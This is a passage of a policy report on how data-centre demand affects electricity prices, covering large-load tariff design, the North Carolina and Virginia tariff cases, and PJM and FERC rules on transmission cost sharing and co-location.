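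*AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, September 2026) uses a model developed at Princeton University to study how much generating capacity investors would build in Texas as demand grows. The model starts with a wholesale price of $30 per MWh and assumes that data centres add an average of 6 GW of demand a year, while other demand grows by 3% a year. An investor decides how much effort to put into building new plants, knowing that each one will lower the price that all the existing plants earn. Eventually the investor stops building even though demand is still growing, and after six years the price has reached $46 to $49 per MWh. If households bore the full increase, they would pay 1.6 to 1.9 cents more per kWh.

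The result depends heavily on who the investor is. In this model, a single owner controls all the power plants in Texas and earns less from every one of them when the price falls. In a competitive market, a new company would ignore its rivals' losses and keep building as long as its own plant made a profit. The model also stops after six years and gives the plants no value after that, which discourages building towards the end. When Crosier and colleagues instead let supply grow at roughly the past decade's pace of 5.8 GW a year, the average price after six years is $33.43, so most of the increase to $46 or more comes from the owner limiting construction. That is a real danger where a few companies own most of the plants, but the result is not a forecast for a market with many competitors.

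According to Beer and colleagues, a nationwide study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas finds that data centres could raise wholesale power prices enough to add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation by 2030, and perhaps twice as much if construction of wind and solar farms slows sharply. The study assumes that higher wholesale costs reach customers at once and that regulators do nothing to protect them.

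### How both groups of studies can be right

The estimates look contradictory when they are put on roughly the same scale.

| Study | Years | Effect on price, cents per kWh | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | 2019–2024 | –0.6 for 10% more demand, all customers | Price rises that all states share |
| Watten and colleagues | 2019–2024 | About –0.5, households | Price rises that all states in a region share |
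| Yue and Zeng | 2010–2024 | About +0.6, households of small utilities | Costs that fall outside the county |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2030 | +0.9 to +1.9, Texas households | Data centres' share of existing network costs |
| Crosier and colleagues | 2025–2031 | +1.6 to +1.9, Texas wholesale price | All network costs |

Most of the contradiction arises because the studies measure different effects, as the last column shows. The studies of past prices measure mainly how data centres spread fixed costs, and they miss much of any increase in regional wholesale prices. The Texas models mainly measure that increase and miss much of the effect of spreading fixed costs.

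Suppose a region sells 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at an average price of 12 cents per kWh, of which 4 cents is wholesale power and 8 cents is the fixed cost of the network. Data centres then add 10% to demand. If the wholesale price stays at 4 cents and the network can carry the extra power, the fixed cost is spread over more sales and falls to 7.27 cents per kWh, which lowers the average price to 11.27 cents. But every customer pays the wholesale price, so if it rises by more than 0.73 cents, or 18%, the average price rises above 12 cents.

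In a region with spare capacity, an extra 10% of demand may hardly move the wholesale price, and data centres lower the average. When capacity is scarce, the price can easily rise by more than 18%. For PJM in early 2026, the market monitor estimated an increase of about 1 cent per kWh from capacity prices alone. That is above the threshold in this example, but the real threshold depends on how much demand data centres have added and what they pay towards the network.

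Watten and colleagues explain in their appendix how growing demand can lower or raise electricity prices. If demand grows a little and companies can build freely, the average price falls when new supply costs less than the current average. They put average wholesale power in the Northeast at around 4 cents per kWh in 2014 to 2016, and the cost of new gas capacity at less than 4 cents even after recent price increases. The total of just under 8 cents is well below the national average retail price of 12 cents in those years, so growth should lower the average. They add that if growth is large enough to raise the market price, customers in a competitive market also pay more for all the power they were already buying, unless they have fixed-price contracts.

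Their comparison uses the average price, but large customers pay less. Industrial customers paid 8.62 cents per kWh in 2025, only slightly more than the cost of new supply in this calculation, excluding any new transmission. A data centre paying that rate would contribute little to the system's fixed costs.

Comparing states also hides part of the effect in a shared market. Data centres in Virginia help to raise the capacity price across most of PJM's territory, so Virginia does not look much worse than its neighbours. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, lists Maryland among the states with acute price increases between 2019 and 2025, while real prices fell in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada. Maryland has far fewer data centres than Virginia but buys capacity in the same auction. Maryland's prices also rose for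 other reasons, but a method that links each state's prices to its own data centres would count any effect of Virginia's data centres on Maryland's prices as evidence in the industry's favour. Watten and colleagues tested for effects from neighbouring states, but their instrument was too weak for this purpose to give an informative result.

If data centres make gas or transformers more expensive nationwide, electricity prices rise in every state, and researchers cannot detect the effect by comparing states. Watten and colleagues expect the effect on gas prices to have been small, since supplying data centres accounted for only about 2% of US gas consumption in 2024.

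The data in both of the main state studies end in 2024, before high capacity prices started to reach customers in June 2025. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) projects that growing demand and ageing equipment will keep network spending high until 2030, and that rising gas exports will expose American power prices to events abroad. More of the network spending will therefore be for new customers, which weakens Wiser and colleagues' explanation for falling prices.

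The Texas models have the opposite bias, because Zhou and colleagues count only the cost of new transmission. Data centres would also take over part of the cost of existing lines. Under the study's main rule, they would pay about 30% of any shared transmission cost. On the study's figures, every $1 billion a year of existing cost shared this way would save households about 0.08 cents per kWh. That would offset part of the 1.64 cents, but offsetting all of it would take many billions of dollars of such costs. Crosier and colleagues leave retail rates for later work.

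Data centres probably did little to raise the average household's bill before 2025, and may have lowered it slightly. Where supply is now short, as in PJM's territory, the increase in wholesale prices is likely to outweigh any such saving, and it will probably last until new plants catch up with demand. No published study yet measures both effects together with data from 2025 and 2026.

### Evidence on cost shifting between classes

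Most of these results are about price levels and give little evidence of whether households are paying costs that data centres caused. If a data centre pays something towards fixed costs but less than its fair share, household bills can fall even while households subsidise it. Bills can also rise because the market price has risen, even if the data centre covers every cost it adds.

The state studies give only indirect evidence on whether costs are shifting to households. Wiser and colleagues found a clear effect on the average price but not on household prices, and they note that utilities have tended to divide costs in ways that favour large customers. According to Utility Dive, household prices rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial customers. This pattern would be expected if costs were shifting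 to households, but also if spending on local distribution grew fastest, because large customers use little of that network.

Watten and colleagues found instead that household prices fell more than business prices when data centres arrived. In a separate comparison within states, households paid about 1% less per unit of electricity when businesses bought 10% more. The researchers take this as evidence against widespread cost shifting. It does make a large shift before 2025 less plausible, but households might have gained more if costs had been divided more fairly.

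A direct test has to compare what data centres pay with what they cost to serve. E3 did this for the Virginia legislature's audit commission in 2024 and found that data centres were paying their proportional share under the existing rates. The Amazon-funded study looked at the company's sites in four utility territories, in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. It found that each site paid an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. Its projections to 2030 also show a surplus, but they do not model how the sites would change supply and demand on the wider system. Four territories chosen for one customer are also a small sample, but the finding that each payment at least covered the added cost is more relevant to cost shifting than any of the state averages.

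The transmission part of the Texas model gives a rare estimate of a future cost shift. Data centres cause all of the $2.7 billion a year of reinforcement, but under the main rule they pay only about $820 million of it, and existing customers pay the other $1.9 billion. This adds 0.52 cents to a household's costs, which is a cost shift in the ordinary sense. The wholesale market adds another 1.12 cents, but that is mostly a price effect that would remain even if data centres paid for every new line.

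According to the Virginia study, regulatory lag was likely to make the balance there harder to keep. Other customers could be left paying for new plants if data centres later switch to another supplier. The study also found that growth on this scale was unlikely to lower rates in the near term unless the utility built plants and lines before or during that growth.

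## Large-load tariffs, clause by clause

A utility's ordinary terms for a large business protect other customers poorly if the business uses much less power than it requested or leaves after a few years. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) explains that a commission then typically lets the utility seek to recover the stranded cost through future rates. Large-load tariffs try to make the departing customer pay instead. The survey rates them as the strongest legal tool now available for this, ahead of older ones such as special bonds to refinance abandoned plants.

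The tariffs have spread quickly. In *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*, Lindemann and Haynes (2026) counted 77 tariffs and service rules from 60 utilities in 36 states at the end of March 2026. Commissions had approved 51 of them and were still considering the other 26. They approved 29 in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years. Bertolacini and colleagues give a lower figure, 25 utilities in 19 states, because they count only approved tariffs written specifically for data centres.

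In September 2026 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group published an analysis of 55 large-load tariffs and similar frameworks, a sample that doesn't update the count of 77. The median minimum contract is 12 years in tariffs proposed since 2025, up from five years in earlier ones, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. Minimum charges and collateral are now standard. Exit fees, ramp schedules and advance payment for studies are becoming more common, as *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) also reports.

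### Who the tariff covers

The size threshold determines which customers have to accept the special terms. A low threshold covers more of the risk, but it also imposes long contracts and collateral on ordinary factories. Nearly all the tariffs approved before 2025 set it at 25 megawatts (MW) or lower, while about two-thirds of those approved in 2025 set it between 50 and 150 MW. A developer might try to avoid a 50 MW threshold by splitting a 90 MW campus into two 45 MW accounts. Some tariffs prevent this by adding together the loads of all a company's sites.

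Some tariffs also put large loads in their own rate class, which makes the cost of serving them easier to see. Without a separate class, a data centre pays the ordinary industrial price, even if the tariff includes every other protection. A guarantee that it will keep paying does little good if that price is too low to cover the cost of serving it.

### Payments before service begins

A developer usually first pays for an engineering study of what its site would need. The fee is small, but it discourages developers from submitting the same project to several utilities to see which answers first.

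The developer may then have to pay for the equipment that connects the site, which keeps it out of the rate base. If the developer pays for a $20 million line and substation, other customers owe nothing for them, even if the site soon closes.

This clause protects them more completely than any other because it doesn't depend on a forecast or on the developer staying in business. However, it works only for equipment that clearly serves one customer. A utility also has little financial reason to ask for the money, since it earns a return only on what it invests itself.

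### The minimum demand charge

Most of what a utility spends to serve a data centre goes on power plants and lines that other customers may also use, so the utility normally recovers the cost through monthly bills. A minimum demand charge keeps those bills from falling below a set amount.

Suppose a customer contracts for 100 MW at $15 per kilowatt (kW) per month, with an 85% minimum, and uses 40 MW. Without the minimum, it would owe 40,000 kW × $15, or $0.6 million a month. With the minimum, it owes 85,000 kW × $15, or $1.275 million. It would owe the same amount for any use up to 85 MW, and $1.5 million if it used the full 100 MW. It pays separately for the energy it uses.

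The minimum also gives developers a reason to request less capacity. Data centres currently use about half the connection capacity they request. If the site in the example expected to need 50 MW, requesting 100 MW would commit it to paying for at least 85 MW. Requesting 60 MW would reduce that commitment to 51 MW and lower its minimum bill by $6.1 million a year, and the utility would build less. An ordinary demand charge doesn't create this incentive, because customers pay nothing for capacity they reserve but never use.

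A minimum below 100% leaves some room for honest error and for customers who become more efficient, but the utility can still lose up to 15% of its expected demand revenue from the site.

### The ramp schedule

A large data centre opens in stages, often over several years, so charging for its full capacity from the first month would be harsh. A ramp schedule sets how much capacity it must pay for each year. A 2025 Maryland bill, which did not pass, would have set the minimum at 50% of final capacity in the first year, then 65%, 80% and 90% in the following three years.

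With this ramp and an 85% minimum, the site in the example would owe at least $43.6 million over its first four years, compared with $61.2 million without the ramp. If the utility can also build in stages, it may need little of the $17.6 million difference. If it has to finish a whole substation or power plant before the first building opens, someone else has to pay for the unused capacity in the meantime. The ramp therefore works best when it follows the utility's construction plan as well as the developer's.

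### Closing in year four

A minimum charge lasts only as long as the contract. Suppose the plant and lines for the 100 MW site cost the utility a level $15.3 million a year for 30 years, which is exactly what the minimum charge brings in. The contract runs for 12 years with no ramp, and the site closes at the end of the fourth. If the utility finds no other use for the equipment, the loss to other customers depends on the exit fee:

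| Exit fee | Site pays on leaving | Left for other customers, years 5 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | $122.4m |
| 25% of the remaining minimum charges | $30.6m | $91.8m |
| Three years of minimum charges | $45.9m | $76.5m |
| All the remaining minimum charges | $122.4m | nothing |

The last row makes the tariff look better than it is, because the equipment still has 18 years of costs left when the contract ends. Those costs come to another $275 million, whether the site closes early or stays for all 12 years. A fee paid at once covers more years of costs than the same amount paid yearly. If the utility used the $122.4 million to pay down its investment and so avoided a 7% return on that amount, the money would cover about 12 years of costs instead of eight, leaving 14 years uncovered.

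In a region where other companies are waiting for power, a utility that loses a customer might find another within months, so its loss would be small. Several tariffs allow for this by reducing the fee if the departing customer finds a replacement. Many also let customers reduce their contracted capacity. Ameren Missouri's tariff allows reductions of up to 20% for free and charges a fee for larger ones, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). The tariff also requires 36 months' notice from a customer who does not want to renew, which gives the utility time to change its plans.

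### Collateral

An exit fee is worth only what the customer can pay. Developers often set up a separate company for each site, and that company may own little apart from the buildings and can go bankrupt. Tariffs therefore require cash, a bank letter of credit or a guarantee from a richer parent company as security.

The Maryland bill would have required collateral equal to half the minimum charges over the whole contract, or $91.8 million for the site in the example. If the site's owner went bankrupt after four years, the collateral would reduce the loss from $122.4 million to $30.6 million. The bill would have waived the requirement for companies with a high credit rating and plenty of cash. The waiver is sensible for a company like Microsoft, whose promise to pay is about as good as a bank's, but it relies on the company staying financially sound for more than 20 years.

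### Three designs compared

Ohio's commission approved a data-centre tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. Virginia's commission approved Dominion's GS-5 rate that November, to take effect in 2027. In the same month Pennsylvania's commission proposed a model tariff for the state's utilities.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5 | Pennsylvania model, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Data centres above 25 MW | Customers of 25 MW or more with steady use | 50 MW, or 100 MW in aggregate |
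| Contract length | 12 years, including a 4-year ramp | 14 years | At least 5 years; ramp of 3 to 5 years by default |
| Minimum demand charge | 85% | 85% for wires, 60% for power plants | 80% |
| Security | A financial sponsor co-signs the contract | Collateral, higher without an investment-grade credit rating | Enough to cover network upgrades |
| Leaving or shrinking | Exit fee | Exit fee of 14 years' minimum charges, due at once; 20% reduction free with 36 months' notice | Reduction of up to 20% after the initial term, with notice |

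The tariffs differ partly because the utilities own different assets. AEP Ohio and Pennsylvania's utilities run the wires, while customers buy power from competing suppliers, so their tariffs don't have to cover the cost of power plants. Dominion also owns power plants, and its GS-5 tariff has to cover those costs too. That makes a longer contract reasonable in Virginia, but it doesn't fully justify a five-year contract in Pennsylvania, where a new substation still takes decades to pay off.

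The percentages are also hard to compare. If $5 of the $15 demand charge in the earlier example covered wires and $10 covered power plants, GS-5's minimum would be $1.025 million a month, less than the $1.275 million under a flat 85% minimum. E3's *Comparing Large Load Tariffs for Data Centers Across U.S. Utilities* (May 2026) noted that no public analysis had yet made this calculation nationwide.

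AEP Ohio had paused new data-centre connections in central Ohio in 2023 and had more than 30 gigawatts of requests. After its tariff took effect, the utility reported that requests had fallen to about 13 gigawatts. Some of the missing projects were probably duplicates or speculation, and some developers may have taken real projects to states with easier terms, but the drop alone does not show how many were in each group. Either way, AEP Ohio no longer has to plan for 17 gigawatts that developers would not pay for under the tariff. The tariff also lets it suspend service to a customer that draws far more than it contracted for, so developers cannot lower their minimum charge by understating their demand.

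Under Pennsylvania's proposal, each large customer would also contribute every year to the local utility's hardship fund, by an amount that depends on its peak demand. This contribution is closer to the rebates described earlier, which help poorer households with high bills whatever caused them. It does not recover any cost of serving the data centre.

Large customers have sometimes proposed terms themselves, as Microsoft did in Nevada in 2026. They have reasons to accept a strict tariff. A published price is more predictable than a private negotiation, and a company with plenty of cash can meet collateral requirements that would force speculative rivals out of the queue.

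### E3's test of GS-5

GS-5 is the tariff E3 tested in the CloudHQ-funded study described earlier. In the main case, a hypothetical 100 MW data centre pays $37 million more than it costs to serve. Bertolacini and colleagues assumed Dominion would buy 60% of its supply from PJM's market and get the rest in equal parts from new solar farms, wind farms, batteries and a gas plant with five miles of new pipeline.

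An increase of less than 5% in the cost of serving the site would erase the surplus, and the prices of some power equipment have recently risen by far more than that. In the most expensive case, the site pays about a tenth less than it costs to serve. Dominion could later ask for higher rates, but other customers would also pay more unless the commission assigned the increase to data centres. The test is reasonable evidence that a data centre on GS-5 pays roughly what it costs to serve, but weaker evidence that other customers will benefit.

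A second test assumes that the utility builds everything and the data centre never opens. Under Dominion's previous terms, which allowed collateral but did not require it, other customers would bear a net cost of $415 million. Under GS-5 they would bear $57 million, or 86% less. Spread over all of Dominion's sales, that is 0.0042 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 50 cents a year for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month.

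This improvement is large, but it depends on the developer paying the exit fee. Collateral from a customer with a good credit rating would cover most of the first year's expected revenue, but no more. E3 calls a complete no-show highly unlikely and notes that the utility could give the capacity to another large user or sell it in PJM's market.

That is a fair answer for one site, but tariffs protect customers less well if demand for AI falls and many developers withdraw together. The utility would then have few replacement customers and would be selling into a weak market. If 50 such sites failed to open, the same household would pay about $25 a year, even if every developer paid its exit fee in full.

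Bertolacini and colleagues also calculate that the utility needs about 13 years to recover the cost of 100 MW of capacity if a data centre uses it, and at least three years more if homes do, because a data centre uses the capacity more steadily. GS-5's 14-year contract therefore leaves a margin of about a year. But the calculation assumes the revenue E3 expects from a busy site. If a site paid only the minimum, recovery would take longer, and the contract could end before the utility had recovered its cost.

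### Increases in the market price

Every clause described so far concerns costs that a utility can attribute to a specific customer. A large-load tariff can recover the cost of dedicated equipment and guard against stranded costs, but it cannot undo an increase in the market price that everyone pays.

Bertolacini and colleagues leave this effect out. They say their study does not address recent prices in PJM's capacity market, and they refer readers to E3's earlier work for Virginia on wholesale prices. Yet the site in their main case gets 60% of its power from that market. In the capacity-auction example earlier, adding 2,250 MW to the requirement cost existing customers about $8 billion a year, or roughly $350 million for every 100 MW. That example used a steep part of the demand curve and a price below the maximum, so it is not a forecast for Virginia. While PJM's price stays at its cap,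 one more data centre cannot raise it. But a price effect anywhere near the one in the example would far exceed the lifetime surplus of $37 million.

Some newer tariffs contain hold-harmless provisions, which are meant to show that existing customers are not subsidising large loads. A data centre can satisfy these provisions and still raise the wholesale price of electricity.

Tariffs can still lower the market price indirectly. If minimum charges and collateral persuade developers to withdraw requests for power they never meant to use, PJM's demand forecast should fall, and so should the amount of capacity everyone has to buy. This would reduce only the part of the price increase caused by exaggerated requests. To limit the effect of data centres that developers do build, a regulator would need to bring in new supply or reduce peak demand.

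### The dispute over Duke's tariff in North Carolina

In November 2026 North Carolina's commission set rules for data centres served by Duke Energy, the state's main utility. The same orders raised Duke's rates by 9.5% over two years, about half the increase the company had first requested, according to WSOC-TV's *Data centers help ease Duke Energy’s rate increase on residential customers* (2026).

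Duke had long maintained that it needed no such rules. *Duke Energy proposes special rules for data centers in North Carolina* (Ouzts) reports that the company served large customers under confidential agreements. The Public Staff, the state's official consumer advocate, disagreed with Duke and argued that existing tariffs did not address the risks posed by customers of 25 MW or more (S&P Global, 2026). These risks were substantial because Duke was using a forecast of 8 GW of large-customer demand by 2035 to help justify 9.7 GW of new gas plants.

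In late June Duke changed its position and proposed a tariff. A coalition of non-profit groups wanted stricter terms:

| | Duke's proposal | Non-profit groups |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 MW | 25 MW |
| Minimum charge | 75% | 85% |
| Minimum contract | 10 or 15 years | 20 years |
| Separate rate class | No | Yes |

For a 100 MW site at $15 per kW-month, a 75% minimum for 15 years guarantees $202.5 million, and an 85% minimum for 20 years guarantees $306 million. Most of the difference comes from the length of the contract. Five more years at 75% add $67.5 million, while raising the minimum to 85% and keeping the 15-year term adds $27 million.

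Duke's rate case settlement in July left the tariff unfinished. WSOC-TV reported that the settlement temporarily excluded from rates three connection projects for unnamed large customers, worth $173.2 million. Duke may ask to recover that money later, and the Public Staff may argue that other customers should not pay it. Governor Josh Stein wanted a legally binding tariff instead of Duke's voluntary pledge to protect households, according to NCLCV's *Duke Energy Reduces Rate Request*.

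The commission then proposed its own model tariff, with a separate class for large customers. In October Duke and several other parties, including large technology companies, proposed a settlement without a separate class. Winckler's *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable* sets out the non-profit groups' objections. The groups accepted that the settlement contained many of the right protections, but thought the upfront payments were too low. They also objected to an "escape hatch" that they said would let a data centre leave after paying 25% of its remaining costs. In the year-four example, a fee of that size left other customers with three-quarters of the loss.

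The commission's November orders fall between the two sides' positions. They apply to data centres above 50 MW, set the minimum charge at 75% and require contracts of at least 15 years for sites above 100 MW (Ward 2026, *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff*). Data centres must help pay for equipment that serves only them and back transmission upgrades with letters of credit. The orders also create a charge for stranded power plants. A data centre may owe this charge when its contract ends and must post security for it in advance. This addresses the weakness in the 12-year example, where the equipment outlived the contract by 18 years.

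How well the tariff works will depend on a formula that the commission has not yet written and on how it assigns some transmission costs, which it has not decided either. Rawe reports in *Duke Energy’s N.C. Customers to See Rate Increase* that the non-profit groups welcomed the tariff but complained that the commission had left the question of who pays for grid upgrades and power plants to further talks. Duke says the terms are meant to protect existing customers. It had already signed agreements for 7.8 gigawatts of large loads by early November, so the treatment of earlier contracts also matters a great deal.

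Will Scott, of the governor's energy task force, told WSOC-TV that the rules are a step in the right direction but leave out the cost of fuel, which all customers would still share. Suppose a utility sells 10 terawatt-hours a year with an average fuel cost of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a new data centre uses 0.745 terawatt-hours from a plant whose fuel costs 4 cents. If everyone pays the new average, existing customers pay about $6.9 million a year more. A minimum demand charge does not change this. Existing customers could also end up paying less, since a new plant may burn less fuel per kilowatt-hour than the old ones. A commission could resolve this by charging data centres for the fuel they add, which would be simpler than most of the other changes under discussion.

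### Contract terms without a separate price

Duke Energy Florida, by contrast, asked in August 2026 to postpone a separate rate for large customers, arguing that the terms of its proposed tariff already protected everyone else, according to Utility Dive's *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*.

That argument is sound for stranded costs, because a minimum charge and an exit fee work the same way at any price. It does not address the concern that the price itself may be too low. A utility with no large data centres yet has little data for a cost study, so waiting a year or two may do no harm unless it signs 15-year contracts in the meantime. A commission that allows the delay could reasonably require those contracts to adopt the new rate once it exists.

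In May 2026, Duke asked South Carolina's commission to collect comments on how to serve new loads of 50 MW or more (South Carolina Public Service Commission, 2026). Duke also needs federal approval for its transmission service terms. FERC approved Duke's rules for large loads in October, despite concerns about cost shifts. Commissioner David Rosner called the new protections "meaningful, if imperfect" and described consumer protections across the country as inadequate (Howland, 2026).

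## Who pays for the transmission that data centres need

A state's large-load tariff sets what a data centre pays its own utility. But several utilities, often in different states, share the high-voltage network, and FERC regulates the price of using it. New lines for data centres in Virginia can therefore raise bills in Maryland or Ohio, no matter how strict Virginia's tariff is.

### Connection lines and network upgrades

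A new data centre usually needs its own line and substation. It may also need a network upgrade, such as thicker wires on a line 50 miles away that would otherwise overload. The upgraded line carries power for everybody as soon as it enters service, even if nobody would have paid for the upgrade without the data centre.

A regulator can charge an upgrade to the customer who made it necessary, or add it to the cost of the whole network and recover it from everyone through the transmission rate. PJM does both. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), anyone who formally requests new service, including the developer of a power plant, owes the full cost of any upgrade that PJM would not otherwise have needed, minus the upgrade's benefits.

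A data centre normally connects through the local utility, which already has transmission service for all its customers and only has to notify PJM that it has more demand to serve. The transmission owner, often the same company as the utility, plans the upgrades, and PJM checks only that they don't harm the wider grid. All the transmission customers in the owner's zone then share the cost. If a power plant needed the same upgrade, its owner would be billed for it.

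PJM also plans larger regional projects itself. For the biggest lines, it divides half the cost among its zones by their share of peak demand, and the other half by each zone's modelled use of the line. A zone with 10% of PJM's peak demand therefore pays at least 5% of the cost, even if its customers don't use the line.

### How the cost reaches household bills

Each transmission owner has its own revenue requirement, which it updates every year under a formula that FERC has approved. Load-serving entities pay a rate based on their customers' demand at the zone's peak:

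Transmission rate = transmission revenue requirement ÷ peak demand in the zone

Suppose a zone has a revenue requirement of $600 million and a peak of 10,000 megawatts (MW), so the rate is $60 per kilowatt a year. A 500 MW data centre needs $400 million of network upgrades. With the 7% return and 40-year life used earlier, the upgrades add $38 million to the revenue requirement in the first full year. The effect on existing customers depends on the rule and on how much power the data centre takes at the peak.

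| Case | Data centre pays per year | Change for existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade rolled in, site at full power | $30.4m | +$7.6m |
| Upgrade rolled in, site draws only 100 MW | $6.3m | +$31.7m |
| Upgrade rolled in, site never opens | nothing | +$38m |
| Site pays for the upgrade and nothing else | $38m | none |
| Site pays for the upgrade and a share of the old network | $66.6m | –$28.6m |
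| Cheaper upgrade ($200m) rolled in, site at full power | $29.5m | –$10.5m |

When the cost is rolled in, existing customers in this zone gain if the upgrade costs less than about $630 per kilowatt of new demand, because the data centre then contributes more to the old network than they contribute to the new equipment. Above that level, they subsidise the data centre. Rolling in the cost also gives the developer little reason to look for a site where the grid has spare capacity, as do retail rates set at average cost.

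Load-serving entities pass the transmission rate on to their customers. Courts have long required state commissions to let utilities recover rates that FERC has approved, so a commission can't block recovery of an upgrade's cost because it thinks the upgrade was unnecessary. It can decide how to divide the cost among retail customers, as Virginia has begun to do by assigning some of it directly. To do that, it has to know which upgrades data centres caused. It also has no power over data centres in other states.

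### What a state tariff can miss

Suppose an electric cooperative accounts for 1,500 MW of the zone's 10,000 MW peak, and the data centre signs a contract with the zone's main utility but never opens. The cooperative's members pay 15% of the $38 million, or $5.7 million a year. The utility may collect a minimum charge from the developer under its state tariff, but that money helps the cooperative only if the utility subtracts it from the transmission revenue requirement. If the utility uses it to lower its own customers' retail bills, the state tariff has worked as intended, but the cooperative's members still pay the full $5.7 million.

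Buckeye, an Ohio electric cooperative, made this argument to FERC. Kansas's commission raised a similar problem on a larger scale. It says minimum payments under its large-load rate plan protect retail customers in Kansas, but not if the regional operator builds lines for large loads that never appear.

Some utilities have closed the gap voluntarily. AES Ohio, for example, agreed in a contract with Amazon to count Amazon's payments towards the utility's transmission revenue requirement. TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, told FERC not to rely on such voluntary agreements.

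### Estimates of the cost

In 2025 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, examined the local transmission projects that utilities had submitted to PJM in 2024 and identified those that would connect data centres. It estimated that utilities in seven states were passing more than $4 billion in connection costs on to PJM's customers through transmission rates. Some of these projects were connections for a single site, which suggests that customers can end up sharing even the costs that are easiest to assign.

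The total is construction cost, which customers repay over decades. On the assumptions in the example, $4 billion of construction adds about $380 million to bills in the first full year. Other customers bear only part of the cost, because data centres also pay the transmission rate once they open. In the first row of the table, existing customers bear $7.6 million of the $38 million, or a fifth. Their share could be much higher if a site uses less power than planned.

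Buckeye gave FERC an even larger figure, attributing about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM to roughly 10 gigawatts of growth in Dominion's zone, most of it from data centres. That is $1,200 per kilowatt, nearly twice the break-even point in the example. The break-even point varies with each zone's rates, but this cost is high enough to make a subsidy likely.

The $12 billion would add about $1.1 billion a year at first. If PJM spread this evenly over its forecast 2026 peak, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $22 a year. The $1.1 billion is less than a fifth of the $6.3 billion that the market monitor attributes to data centres in the latest capacity auction. However, capacity prices could fall once supply catches up, while customers will pay for these lines for decades.

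Buckeye has an interest in this dispute because its members help to pay for the lines. Its figure also doesn't separate the cost of serving data centres from the cost of providing other benefits. A group of environmental organisations told FERC that PJM's recent regional projects often have several causes at once. The $12 billion is better evidence of the scale of construction than of how much households are subsidising.

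### The case for sharing the cost

Some of these other benefits are substantial. A new line can bring in power from cheaper plants, maintain supply when an older line fails, or replace equipment near the end of its life. It may last 40 years or more, and by then the data centre that prompted it may have closed and other customers may be using it.

Transmission capacity also comes in large units. Suppose the cheapest sensible upgrade has room for 1,000 MW and the first data centre needs 500 MW. If the first developer pays for the whole upgrade, the next one gets its capacity free. Each developer then has a reason to wait for someone else to go first, or to press for a smaller upgrade that the utility will have to replace within a few years. A regulator can reduce this problem by making later customers repay part of the first one's cost, but someone still bears the risk that those customers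 never come.

It is also arguably unfair to charge only the newcomer for upgrades. Existing customers didn't pay individually for the lines that connected their towns, and a factory that has doubled its demand over 20 years may have caused as many upgrades as a new data centre. Charging the data centre for its upgrade as well as a full share of the old network, as in the $66.6 million case, would make it pay far more than the cost it adds and leave existing customers better off than if it had never come.

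These are good arguments for sharing costs in proportion to benefits, but they don't justify sharing every cost by peak demand. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a plan to spread the cost of PJM's largest new lines over all its utilities, because FERC had not shown that Midwestern utilities would benefit enough. PJM's half-and-half rule for regional lines is a compromise between sharing by benefit and sharing by peak demand. Its rule for local upgrades includes no test of who benefits within the zone.

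In June 2026 Maryland's ratepayer advocate brought the same issue back to FERC, claiming that PJM improperly charges customers for data-centre projects that don't benefit them (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). The claim will be easier to support for a line that mainly carries power into northern Virginia than for one that also relieves congestion in Maryland.

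### Data centres beside power plants

A data centre can reduce its need for new transmission by connecting directly to a power plant, on the plant's side of its grid connection. This arrangement, called co-location, raises the question of how much the data centre should pay for a grid it may use only when the plant breaks down.

PJM's older rules let a utility subtract any amount of power generated on a customer's site from the demand on which the utility pays transmission charges. A 500 MW data centre with a 500 MW plant could therefore owe nothing for transmission. At the rate in the example, it would avoid $30 million a year while still relying on the grid for backup.

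In FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), issued that December, the commissioners found PJM's rules for co-location unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear, and because they ignored the ability of some data centres to limit their use of the grid. FERC told PJM to limit the subtraction and to offer new kinds of service. The supplier of a co-located data centre now has to choose between three arrangements:

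- Ordinary network service for the site's full demand. An interim version lets the site take power while the utility builds the necessary upgrades, but PJM can interrupt it.
- Firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts. A 500 MW site could reserve 100 MW, and the grid would not have to be ready to supply the other 400.
- Non-firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts, which PJM can interrupt.

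A site that chooses anything less than full service needs equipment that stops it from drawing more than its limit. Without this equipment, planners would have to build for its full demand anyway.

The order also protects the grid's existing supply. According to Mondaq's *FERC directs PJM to facilitate faster integration of large electric loads*, a plant that already serves the grid can't switch its capacity to a new co-located data centre until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and the plant's owner has to pay for them. This is direct assignment to the power plant instead of the data centre, though the plant's owner will presumably try to recover the cost in the price it charges the data centre.

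On 18 June 2026 FERC revised parts of the order, settled certain rates and terms for the new services, and told PJM to rewrite some of its proposed rules. It also accepted a 50 MW limit on subtracting on-site power. Blank Rome (2026) notes that FERC acknowledged the limit's economic consequences but weighed them against reliability and the risk of cost shifting. The decisions bind PJM, although some detailed tariff language still needed approval, and opponents can now take their remaining objections to court.

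### FERC's orders of June 2026

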